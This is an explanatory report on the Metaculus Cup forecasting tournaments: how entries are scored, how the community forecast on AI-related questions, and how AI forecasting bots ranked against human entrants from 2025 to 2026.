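# AI questions in the 2025 Metaculus Cup tournaments

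## What is the Metaculus Cup, and how are entrants scored?

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest on current events. Metaculus, an online platform where people assign probabilities to future events, launched it in 2025 and runs it three times a year. The opening questions included who would win the Tour de France and what defense spending target NATO would agree on. Some questions concern artificial intelligence, such as the release of a model, a change at an AI company, or the outcome of a bill. People compete alongside bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts without human help.

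The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. It resembles a prediction market, but forecasters enter probabilities directly instead of trading shares whose prices represent the probability of an event. Metaculus combines their entries into one forecast and scores each forecaster once the answer is known.

Anyone with an account can forecast on a question from its opening date to its closing date, and can revise their forecast as often as they like. The question's page includes resolution criteria, written in advance, that define what counts as a yes and often name the source used to decide. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract and follows them even where they conflict with the background text on the same page. After the question closes, an administrator checks the criteria against events and announces the official answer, called the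 resolution. For example, Metaculus' *What will be the ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a question about how the cup's best bot would score relative to the top five entrants, opened on June 23, 2025, closed on August 23 and was scheduled to resolve on September 1.

Questions that Metaculus annuls or resolves as ambiguous do not count toward anyone's score. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if reports conflict too much to establish what happened. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the question's wording did not cover them, or if a key assumption behind the question turned out to be false.

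### From the Quarterly Cup to the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup grew out of the Quarterly Cup, which offered a few new questions each week and settled all of them by the end of the quarter. Metaculus' *Q4 2024 Quarterly Cup* (2024) had 49 questions and ran from October 8, 2024 to January 10, 2025. The next edition opened on January 13 with questions on California wildfires, the Super Bowl's audience and the number of executive orders Donald Trump would issue. Bots forecast on copies of the questions in a separate contest, according to the announcement of Metaculus' *Quarterly Cup Tournament* (2025).

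In May 2025 Metaculus replaced the quarterly format with three four-month seasons a year (spring, summer and fall) and a larger prize pool (christian, 2025, *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool*). Each Friday Metaculus lists the coming week's questions, four on average, and opens them on Monday, so entrants have a weekend to prepare and to point out flaws in the wording. Metaculus may add questions midweek when news breaks. Many questions close early in the season, but a few stay open to the end.

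Metaculus awards $3,500 of the $5,000 for forecasts and $1,500 for comments. The comment money goes to the ten best comments on cup questions: $300 for the first, $250, $200 and $150 for the next three, and $100 each for the other six. Metaculus picks them for clear reasoning, useful information or a good argument that the crowd's forecast is wrong, and a comment can win even if its author is mistaken. One person can win several of these prizes, up to a total of $750. Nobody reached that limit in the first season, so Metaculus' question *Will a participant reach the $750 comment prize cap*, which drew 169 forecasters, resolved no.

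According to Metaculus, the Summer 2025 cup ran from May 5 to September 1. The Fall 2025 cup probably ran from about the start of September 2025 to about the start of January 2026. This is an inference from the calendar of Metaculus' bot-only tournaments, whose seasons match the cup's and begin each January, May and September. According to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, most questions in the fall bot tournament were due to resolve between January 1 and January 20, 2026, and the spring one was to begin on January 5. The calendar has changed little since. The Fall 2026 cup runs from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027 with the same $5,000, and Metaculus will add $2,500 if the crowd's forecasts beat those of a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

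### Who may enter

Entry is free and open worldwide to anyone aged 13 or over. Under the competition rules, last modified in June 2025, each person may enter only once, and a second account voids all of that person's entries (Metaculus, 2025). Metaculus employees, their immediate family and members of their household may not take part. US sanctions law prevents Metaculus from paying winners in some countries, including Russia and Cuba, but people there can still compete for rankings and medals.

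Bots may enter the cup, and some now finish near the top, but they cannot win prizes. The general rules exclude bots from prize money unless a contest makes an exception, and Metaculus confirmed in 2026 that the cup does not. It recommends the cup to bot makers as a way to measure their bots against people. Human entrants may use AI tools if their final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding, so people on the leaderboard may have had considerable help from AI.

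Pro Forecasters are people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to forecast. The rules do not mention them, but exclude contractors only if their contract forbids entry, so a Pro whose contract has no such clause can compete. A note on Metaculus' question about the comment cap lists Pros as eligible for comment prizes on most questions in the Summer 2025 cup. This fits that reading, but is weaker evidence than a rule.

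### The community prediction

Metaculus combines the current forecasts on a question into a single number, the community prediction. On a yes/no question, this is a weighted median, the probability with half the forecasts' total weight on either side. Newer forecasts get more weight, which helps the prediction reflect recent news, and one person who enters 1% or 99% barely moves it. For a multiple-choice question, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a numeric question, it averages the forecasters' probability distributions. By default, it leaves bots out of all these calculations.

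Metaculus illustrates the method with a question that stays open for five days. Alex forecasts 80% throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar joins on the second day with a forecast of 20%. The community prediction is 70% on the first day, 60% on the second and third, and 50% on the last two. Bailey's withdrawal affects the community prediction only from the fourth day on.

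Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, partly so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones and partly to prevent copying. The community prediction outperforms most of the forecasters who contribute to it, because their errors tend to cancel out, and Metaculus reports that it has ranked in the top 10 of the site's overall leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. An entrant who copied it from the start would do well without any work, so Metaculus hides it for a long initial period on many tournament questions. Once it is public, Metaculus advises cup entrants to consult it.

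### Baseline and peer scores

All of Metaculus' current scores are based on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0, and any lower probability gives a negative score. The penalty for being wrong grows steeply as a forecast approaches 0% or 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 points if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 points if the forecaster is wrong. Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the worst losses finite.

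The baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. On a yes/no question that means 50%. With p for the probability given to the actual outcome, the formula in an older version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is:

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, and certainty in the right answer would score +100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no.

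Because of this lopsidedness, forecasters can expect the best score only by reporting what they actually believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. Entering 80% earns 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28 on average. Entering 90% earns +21 on average, and entering 99% loses 34.

The cup ranks entrants by a different measure, the peer score, which compares each forecast with the other forecasts on the same question. It is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else, times 100:

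peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that each of the other forecasters gave to the actual outcome. The scores on any question add up to zero, so one entrant can gain only if others lose. If everyone enters 97% on an easy question, they all score almost nothing, even if they are right. Comparing entrants with each other adjusts for difficulty, but it also makes each score depend on who else took part. The community prediction has an average peer score of 12.9, which is a useful benchmark for a good score.

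Metaculus' own figures confirm that the logarithm is natural. Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* puts the best possible peer score on a yes/no question at +691, which is 100 × ln(0.999/0.001). The older version gives +996, which would require a base-2 logarithm, next to a formula with natural logarithms. The example of Alex and Bailey shows that the natural logarithm is correct. On the first of five days, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%. The answer turns out to be yes, and Alex earns +6 for that day. The natural logarithm gives 100 × ln(0.8/0.6) / 5, or 5.8, while base 2 would give 8.3.

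Suppose three forecasters enter 80%, 60% and 50% on a yes/no question. If the answer is yes, the first has a log score of ln 0.8 = −0.223. The other two have −0.511 and −0.693, an average of −0.602. The difference is 0.379, which gives the first forecaster a peer score of about +38. If the answer is no, the scores use the probabilities the forecasters gave to no, which are 20%, 40% and 50%. The first forecaster's log score is then −1.609 against an average of −0.805 for the others, and the peer score is about −80.

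| Forecast | Baseline if yes | Baseline if no | Peer if yes | Peer if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +67.8 | −132.2 | +37.9 | −80.5 |
| 60% | +26.3 | −32.2 | −5.3 | +23.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −32.6 | +57.0 |

If the answer is yes, the forecaster who said 60% loses points despite thinking yes was more likely than no, because someone else gave yes a higher probability. The forecaster who said 80% stands to lose about twice as much as they could gain, so they come out ahead on average only if the true chance of a yes is above 68%.

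### From scores to a rank

These are scores at a single moment. For the cup, Metaculus averages them from a question's opening to its scheduled close, counting any time when an entrant had no active forecast as zero. Suppose the 80% forecaster joins halfway through, while the other two keep their forecasts throughout. If the answer is yes, the 80% forecaster scores zero for the first half and +38 for the second, which averages to +19. If the answer is no, the loss shrinks from 80 to 40.

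Metaculus defines coverage as the share of a question's open time during which an entrant had a forecast standing, here 50%. On some questions, Metaculus gives the period when the community prediction is hidden a fixed share of the coverage, so that entrants who wait for the prediction lose more coverage. If that share is half, they can reach at most 50% coverage, however short the hidden period was.

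An early resolution has the same effect as a late start. If the event happens halfway through the scheduled period, everyone scores zero for the remaining half, so even a forecaster who was right from the first day gets only half of the full score. Questions of the form "will this happen before a given date?" can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Without this rule, forecasters would have an incentive to start near 100% on such questions and come down later.

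Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% for the first week and 5% after that. Without the zeros, this forecast gets a baseline score of +36 on average, while a gamble of 99% for the first week and 5% afterward gets +68. With the zeros, the honest forecast averages +56 and the gamble +48.

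A spot score uses only the forecast standing at one moment, by default when the community prediction becomes visible, instead of averaging over time. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, and coverage is either 100% or 0%. Metaculus uses spot peer scores in its bot-only tournaments and takes them when each question closes, so a bot needs to forecast only once. In the cup, a forecast keeps earning or losing points until the entrant changes it, so an entrant's score suffers if they stop following the news.

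Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of these time-averaged peer scores over all the questions in the season. It uses the sum because an average would put people who got lucky on a handful of questions at the top. A skipped question adds zero, which favors bots because they can easily forecast on every question. Metaculus can give a question less weight if its outcome depends heavily on that of another.

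Each entrant's share of the $3,500 prize pool is proportional to the square of their total score, so someone with 1,000 points receives four times as much as someone with 500. A negative total earns nothing. In tournaments that end after June 1, 2025, including every season of the Metaculus Cup, Metaculus pays no prize below $50 and divides the leftover money among those who scored higher.

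## What did the 2025 cups ask about AI, and how good were the community's forecasts?

Only one AI question is clearly linked to a 2025 cup. In June 2025, Metaculus asked how the best bot in the Summer cup would score relative to the top five participants. The site had many other AI questions open that year, on model releases, AI companies and laws, but those with a known forecast and outcome ran outside the cup, so most of the evidence on how well the crowd forecast AI in 2025 comes from elsewhere on Metaculus. It is unconfirmed whether the cups had questions on Grok or DeepSeek releases, the top place in the model ranking LMArena, OpenAI's restructuring, Anthropic's copyright settlement, California's AI law SB 53 or the delay of the EU AI Act.

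Dates are usually enough to show that a question wasn't in a cup, because cup questions have to resolve within a four-month season. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened two years before the Summer cup and could have stayed open until May 2026. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened in February, more than two months before the cup began. Among the questions written by users of the site, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) was labeled as part of a separate project, Understanding AI With Timothy B. Lee, and *When will Google first release Gemini 3.0?* (mrbenmoore, 2025) allowed forecasts until July 2026. The closing date also rules out Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium* (2025), and the opening date rules out Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI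 as of December 31st* (2024), which is about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its models.

| Question (all outside the cup) | Opened | Community forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will OpenAI announce GPT-5? | Mar 15, 2023 | Last: Aug 14, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 |
| When will GPT-5 be available to the general public? | Mar 28, 2024 | Last: Aug 12, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 |
| Will OpenAI rate any AI system Medium or higher for autonomy, before safeguards, by the end of 2025? | Dec 4, 2024 | Last: 99.9% | Yes |
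| Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025? | Feb 27, 2025 | Last: 99.9% | Yes |
| Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act become law before July 2026 with an AI moratorium of at least five years? | Jun 30, 2025 | Latest known: 0.1% | Signed without the provision |
| When will Google first release Gemini 3.0? | Aug 5, 2025 | Early: Oct 27, 2025. Mid-November: Nov 22, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 |

### Why the last forecast flatters the crowd

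Last forecasts often include news that had already settled or nearly settled the question, so they can overstate forecasters' skill. By this measure, the forecasters look excellent. They gave 99.9% to an event that happened and missed the date of GPT-5 by a week.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Metaculus page for the question of whether it would be announced in 2025 now reads: "The community gave this a 100% chance, and it resolved Yes." Metaculus resolved the question on August 8, so forecasters had time to watch the announcement and then enter 99.9%, the site's maximum. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a burst of such updates moves it quickly. The final figure therefore doesn't show what the 393 forecasters thought in the spring, when the answer was still in doubt.

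Forecasts also improve when time passes and nothing happens. Each week without a new law, for example, leaves less time to pass one before a deadline, so a sensible forecaster lowers the probability. The community's forecast that the US would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before January 1, 2026 fell from 5% to 1% by the last two months of 2025. Forecasting 1% a few weeks before the deadline takes much less foresight than doing so a year earlier.

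The long-running GPT-5 question asked for a date, and the community's last median forecast, August 14, was only seven days late, but part of that accuracy was luck. According to Metaculus, the middle half of the community's probability ran from July 30 to September 12. At least a quarter of the probability was therefore on dates that had already passed when OpenAI made its announcement, presumably because some of the 1,229 forecasters had not updated old entries. Excluding those dates would have moved the median later, to somewhere between August 14 and September 12, probably in late August.

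The question on public availability has the same flaw. The community's last median forecast was August 12, which was five days too late, and it put a quarter of the probability on dates before August 3.

A score averaged over a question's life is harder to inflate. On the announcement question, the community's baseline score was 7.0. That average includes zeros for the time after the question resolved early, about a quarter of the scheduled period, but without them it is still only about 9. The community's peer score was 59.2, far above its usual average of 12.9. The community did much better than its typical member, but over more than two years it did only slightly better than a forecaster who knew nothing about OpenAI. On the availability question, which Metaculus opened a year later, the community's baseline score was 11.6 and its peer score was 47.0.

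These averages can also make good forecasts look poor when a question resolves yes early. The question about model autonomy had a last forecast of 99.9% but a baseline score of just 7.9. OpenAI rated its o3-mini model Medium risk for autonomy on January 31, 2025, 58 days into a question scheduled to run for 392. If Metaculus resolved the question then, even a forecaster who was certain from the first day would have averaged only about 15. The crowd, which was only seven people, scored what a steady forecast of about 72% would have earned, which is decent but far below 99.9%.

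Day-by-day forecasts are easier to find for some tournament questions on other subjects. *The world's most accurate AI predictions*, the website of Mantic, a London start-up that enters a bot in the cup, describes several. One question was whether the BRICS group of emerging economies would invite a new member at its 2025 summit. The community's forecast stayed around 70% for much of June, then dropped sharply after a commenter found evidence that Brazil, the host, opposed new invitations. BRICS invited nobody. A 70% forecast for something that does not happen has a baseline score of −74, but the community's last forecast alone does not show those weeks of error.

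The crowd was also slow on Revolut, a financial technology company waiting for Britain to lift the restrictions on its banking license. In mid-May, both the community and Mantic's bot gave approval by late July about a 65% chance. By mid-June, the bot had dropped to 5%, while the community was still at 52%. Britain did not lift the restrictions by the deadline. Mantic chose these examples to advertise its bot, so they show that the crowd can be slow, but not how often it is.

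### Gemini, company events and regulation

Gemini 3 is the only model release with both an early and a late forecast. The early Metaculus median, from 26 forecasters, was October 27, 2025. By mid-November, three more people had joined and the median was November 22. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, so the error fell from 22 days to four. Some of that improvement was automatic, since the forecast had to move once October 27 had passed. Press reports also helped, including a November 15 Business Insider report that described the release as imminent.

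There is less evidence on company events. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved no, but it belonged to the Fall 2025 tournament for bots. A question on Meta's earnings was probably not a cup question either, because company earnings were a topic of the Market Pulse Challenge, another contest that Mantic entered. The community did badly on it, even though it follows Meta closely. Both the community and Mantic's bot expected earnings of roughly $6.50 to $7.50 per share in the first report after September 2025, in line with recent quarters. Actual earnings were $1.05 per share because a new US tax law led to a large one-off charge. According to Mantic, its bot had found the tax change in company filings and gave more probability to a very low result, while the community gave almost none.

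The crowd's low forecasts on regulation matched what happened but are weak evidence of skill. Drafts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law, would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. The question about that moratorium opened on June 30, 2025. The next day, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and Trump signed the act on July 4. Because the vote came so soon after the question opened, the 0.1% forecast from 19 forecasters was most likely a reaction to the news.

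Another question was about rules requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models to the US government. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting requirements remain* (2025) is a copy of an older question, and its forecast includes bots. The combined forecast that the rules would still be in place at the end of 2025 was 15% on the copy and 5% on the original. Trump had revoked the executive order behind the rules in January, which made the lower forecast more plausible. The bots may not account for the whole gap, because the copy also gave old and new forecasts equal weight.

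### Forecasts about the bots themselves

The biggest errors came on questions about how well bots would forecast.

| Question | Opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will the best bot's score compare with those of the top five participants in the Summer 2025 cup? | Jun 23, 2025 | About 40% | Over 80% |
| Will one of Metaculus's own bots finish among the first 100 in the Q1 2025 Quarterly Cup? | Early 2025 | Pros 0.7%, bots 81% | Yes |
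| Will the best bot in a quarterly bot tournament beat the Pros' combined forecast before July 2025? | Jul 20, 2024 | Last: 19% | No |

The ratio in the Summer cup question is the best bot's total score divided by the average total of the five leading participants. Forecasters expected about 40%, which would mean 400 points for the best bot if those five averaged 1,000. Mantic's bot, which came eighth, achieved more than twice that ratio. Forecasters made the 40% forecast early, without the kind of late news that was available for the final GPT-5 forecasts. But the cup had been running for seven weeks when the question opened, so they already had some results to use. They also had reason to be cautious, because no bot had yet finished in the top ten in the series.

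Pro Forecasters made a more extreme error a few months earlier, when they put the chance that one of Metaculus's own bots would finish in the top 100 of the Q1 2025 Quarterly Cup at 0.7%. Bots put it at 81%, and it happened. According to Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the Pros relied too much on the standings at the time. One of them, Zaldath, noted that two Metaculus bots were in 277th and 299th place and expected them to stay there. Early standings depend on the few questions that have resolved, and a bot that forecasts on every question can rise a long way as the rest resolve.

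The bots were right partly because they lacked information. Metaculus explains that they failed to find their current rank and relied instead on general optimism about AI progress. One bot wrote that it could not find specific rankings but that AI models had been competitive. A forecaster who had seen the 277th-place ranking and still given 81% would have shown much better judgment.

On the logarithmic scale, the Pros' forecast of 0.7% for an event that happened has a baseline score of −616, while the bots' 81% scores +70. Compared directly, the bots' forecast beat the Pros' by 475 points. Wilson and Bash, who ran Metaculus's comparison of bots and Pros that quarter, had a team of ten Pros forecast on 100 of the 424 questions that the bots received. One gap of 475 points shifts the average over those 100 questions by almost five points.

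Metaculus features the top-100 question in a list of the widest gaps between bots and Pros, so it is not a typical case. The list also includes two questions on which the bots did better. Pros gave a 6% chance that youth unemployment in China would exceed 18% in August 2024, while bots gave 62%, and it did exceed 18%. Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, while bots gave 20%, and he did not attend. Still, the Pros have beaten the best custom-built bots in every season of Metaculus's comparison.

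Metaculus' *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament* (2024) asked about that overall record, and the crowd was right to doubt the bots. Its last forecast gave them a 19% chance of beating the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025, and they did not. But in 2026, the Metaculus forecast on a question with 185 forecasters was a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human pros in a tournament before 2030.

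### Did forecasters underestimate AI?

Forecasters underestimated the bots on two of these three questions. Both were about a bot's ranking in an open contest, where a program benefits from forecasting on every question and updating often. The third compared bots with Pros on the same set of questions, and those who doubted the bots were right. Forecasters may have judged the bots' accuracy fairly well but underestimated how much the cup rewards persistence. Three questions are too few to establish this. A simpler explanation that also fits the two misses is that people extrapolated from the bots' past results while the bots were improving.

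Evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI is weaker. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey in which people forecast that year's AI developments. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Epoch AI describes the survey's results on OpenAI's risk ratings as mixed, and a few early Metaculus forecasts were also wrong in both directions. Six forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* gave a 27% chance of a High rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 2025. In July, OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks. Eight forecasters gave a 40% chance of a High rating for persuasion, but OpenAI stopped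 tracking persuasion under its rating system in April.

The release-date forecasts were not consistently too early or too late either. GPT-5 was released a week earlier than the crowd's last median forecast, and Gemini 3 three weeks later than an early median forecast.

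## How did bots and people rank in the cups?

The best bot in the cup finished 25th in early 2025. In August 2026, with the summer season nearly over, a bot was in first place.

| Cup | Entrants | Best bot | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 Quarterly Cup | 617 | Metac-o1 | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | 549 | Mantic | 8th |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | Mantic | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | Preseen | 3rd |
| Summer 2026 (standings on August 20) | not known | laertes | 1st |

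### A 25th place in early 2025

In September, TIME (2025) reported that a bot Metaculus had built on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, placed 25th in June. No cup ended in June. The result comes from the Q1 2025 Quarterly Cup, which opened in January. Wilson and Bash report the same rank and model for that cup.

Metaculus entered two of its own simple bots in that cup. They forecast repeatedly on the same questions as everyone else and received ordinary peer scores. Metac-o1 came 25th, while Metac-GPT4o, which used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, finished near the bottom. Metaculus gave all its bots the same prompt that quarter, so the difference in language models probably explains much of the gap.

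The model received the question, its resolution criteria, the date and a summary of articles from AskNews, a news service. The prompt instructed the model to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario each for a no and a yes. It also included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gave a probability. On at least one question, Metac-o1 ran this process five times, combined the answers into one forecast, and repeated the whole process every two days.

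*What will the highest rank of metac-GPT4o or metac-o1 be* (skmmcj, 2025) asked for the better of the two bots' final places in the cup. The community forecast 121st. The question resolved as 34th, and Metac-o1's forecast was much closer than the community's. The points Metac-o1 earned on this one question, out of 42, then lifted it from 34th to 25th.

### Mantic's eighth place in Summer 2025

The Summer 2025 cup had 60 questions. Entrants had to forecast how the front line in Ukraine would move, how much *Superman* would earn worldwide in its opening weekend, whether a major hurricane would hit the Atlantic coast before September, and whether Elon Musk and Donald Trump would insult each other in public between certain dates.

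Mantic's bot came eighth of 549 entrants, according to TIME, and was the first bot to reach the top ten in the series. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the number of entrants as 551. Mantic had announced itself only around August 27, a few days before the cup ended, with $4 million from investors and a team that included engineers from Google DeepMind and other firms, according to UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025).

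Mantic beat nearly all of the individual forecasters, with only seven people finishing ahead of it. TIME also put it five places behind the community prediction, which combines the individual forecasts. This suggests that the community prediction would have ranked about third.

Ben Shindel, a materials scientist and one of the best-known human entrants, placed third in a recent competition. He said that Metaculus generally attracts the more serious forecasters, according to an Atlantic article quoted in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*. If he is right, eighth place is more impressive than it would be against the same number of casual guessers.

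Keeping up with 60 questions is a lot of work for a person. TIME reported that a top forecaster can need days for a single question, and that the work can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs a forecasting initiative at the research organization RAND, told the magazine that people would need months just to make first forecasts on all the topics RAND follows. Cup entrants work less thoroughly, but they face the same problem on a smaller scale.

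### How Mantic's system works

Mantic described an early version of its system to Wilson and Bash after the first quarter of 2025, when Mantic had a team of five. The system drew on news, Wikipedia, economic and financial data, and forecasts from other sources. It used some basic forecasting techniques, such as starting from the base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past) and leaning toward the status quo.

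OpenAI's o3-mini model produced the final probabilities. Mantic chose it because it was fast, fairly cheap and had done well in internal tests. Reasoning models like o3-mini also seemed to give more consistent forecasts when Mantic reran them on the same information. The company planned to replace it with its own models in the second quarter, around the time the Summer cup began.

This early version came third in Metaculus's bot-only tournament that quarter and was the best entry from outside Metaculus. Metac-o1 won with a stronger model and a simple prompt. Wilson and Bash saw Mantic's result as some evidence that scaffolding helps. Scaffolding is the software around a language model that finds information, splits up the work and combines the answers. They were cautious because most other prize winners had gained little from theirs.

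By the Summer cup, the system divided forecasting problems into jobs and assigned them to models from several companies. According to the Guardian's report on the contest, these jobs include researching the history behind a question, following current news and playing out scenarios. The system also updates its forecasts often, which is a particular advantage in the cup because Metaculus averages scores over time.

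### Fourth in Fall 2025

Mantic's bot did better in the next season, finishing fourth of 539 and ahead of six Pro Forecasters, according to Mantic. This was the highest score by an AI in the cup up to that point. The company lists geopolitics, elections, technology and energy among the topics.

Forecasters had expected Mantic to finish lower. A Metaculus question about its place in the Fall cup, listed as a similar question on skmmcj's question page, had a median forecast of ninth from 55 people. The middle half of their probability ran from fifth to 16th, so they put at least three quarters of it on fifth place or worse. Ninth was almost the same as the bot's summer result, so the forecasters seem to have assumed that it would roughly repeat that performance, which was reasonable after a single good season.

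The bot did less well against people on financial questions. It came 17th of 147 in the fourth-quarter Market Pulse Challenge, which covered company earnings, share returns and bond yields. It beat two Pros and scored more than twice as much as the next-best AI, according to Mantic.

### People keep the top two places in Spring 2026

The Spring 2026 cup drew 1,130 entrants, about twice as many as the season before. It had around fifty questions, including who would win Nepal's election and whether the United States would attack Iran. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that people came first and second, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. The top ten also included Mantic's bot, another bot called laertes, and the forecasters Shindel and MarcosO.

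Alexander thought people and bots were statistically tied, given how much luck a forecasting contest involves. He thought people were slightly better in most subjects and bots slightly better in finance. Preseen's bot had recently won a Market Pulse contest against human entrants including MarcosO.

Some of the bots' advantage comes from reading things that most people would not. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, gives two examples from recent questions. For one, the company's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files, and for another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. He has a stake in Preseen's success, but a year earlier he had written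 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

He also describes weaknesses. Bots cannot always open web pages that people can read, especially pages that depend on JavaScript. They sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

Alexander tried a similar system from another company, FutureSearch. He asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (additional AI agents that share the work) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a highly skilled human forecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. It will be years before anyone knows which forecast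 was best. At that price, a bot maker could afford to repeat the research whenever there is news, which would exhaust a human forecaster.

Scaffolding also helps explain why outside companies' bots have overtaken the simple ones that Metaculus runs. Metaculus has estimated that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. That estimate was about nine months old by the summer of 2026, and several people in the field told Alexander it was too low. By November, Alexander (2026) put the gap between specialized forecasting systems and ordinary models at about six months in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

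The cup's rules allow human forecasters to use AI. According to de Neufville, the best of them already rely on it to find information and supplement their own analysis.

### A bot takes the lead in Summer 2026

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's cup and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030, according to Alexander. With the season already under way, Shindel, MarcosO, Mantic's bot and laertes were in the top ten again, but Preseen's bot had fallen from third in the spring to about 40th.

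By August 20, eight days before the fall cup opened, laertes was first. According to de Neufville, bots held five of the top ten places, including three of the top five.

| Place on August 20, 2026 | Entrant | Person or bot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

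laertes led Shindel by 40 points, or about 6% of the bot's total. A single question can change a score by that much. In the earlier example with three forecasters, the one who said 80% gained 38 points if the answer was yes and lost about 80 if it was no. Shindel could still have overtaken laertes if they disagreed on a question that had yet to resolve. He was also the highest-ranked forecaster eligible for prize money, since bots cannot win any.

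In Summer 2025, the best bot had a little over 80% of the average score of the top five entrants, twice what forecasters had expected. In the standings on August 20, 2026, laertes had about 112% of the top-five average for that cup. The comparison is rough because the top five were all people in 2025 but included three bots in 2026.

It is unconfirmed whether laertes kept its lead to the end. In November, Alexander named the Metaculus Cup as a contest in which AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people, which is consistent with either a bot win or a narrow second place.

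The 15% forecast from July would get a baseline score of about −174 if a bot won and +77 if a person won. A single bot win would not prove the forecast unreasonable, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. But it would follow several other forecasts that underestimated bots, including the 121st place expected of Metaculus's bots in early 2025 and the ninth place expected of Mantic that fall. By August 20 the July forecast was out of date, because a bot that leads with little time left has a much better chance than 15%.

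The Fall 2026 cup is still running. Its final ranking will have to wait until after the season closes on January 1, 2027.

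## How much does a rank in the cup say about skill?

More than nine in ten entrants in each recent cup skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Because Metaculus ranks by total score, anyone who forecasts reasonably well on everything will pass hundreds of people who barely took part. Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs its comparisons of AI and people, advised caution about Mantic's eighth place in Summer 2025, partly because most entrants were amateurs and some forecast on only a handful of questions.

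### Casual entrants

Metaculus entered a simple bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in both 2025 cups, and one built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet in Spring 2026.

| Cup | Model | Place among all entrants | Place among those who forecast on over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
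| Spring 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

These bots rose from the top 7% of all entrants to the top 4% and then the top 3%, but they finished in the lower half of the regulars every time. The Spring 2026 bot ranked ten places lower than its predecessor but had a better percentile because the number of entrants had doubled.

The regulars kept up with 60 questions for four months, so they are probably keener and better than the average forecaster, and a few of them are bots themselves. A good forecaster could finish 37th of 51 among them.

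Each bot has the same place in both columns, so everyone who finished ahead of it had also forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Mantic's bot placed eighth of 51 regulars in Summer 2025 and fourth of 42 in the fall. The presence of casual entrants explains much of the apparent success of Metaculus's simple bots, but not the success of Mantic's bot.

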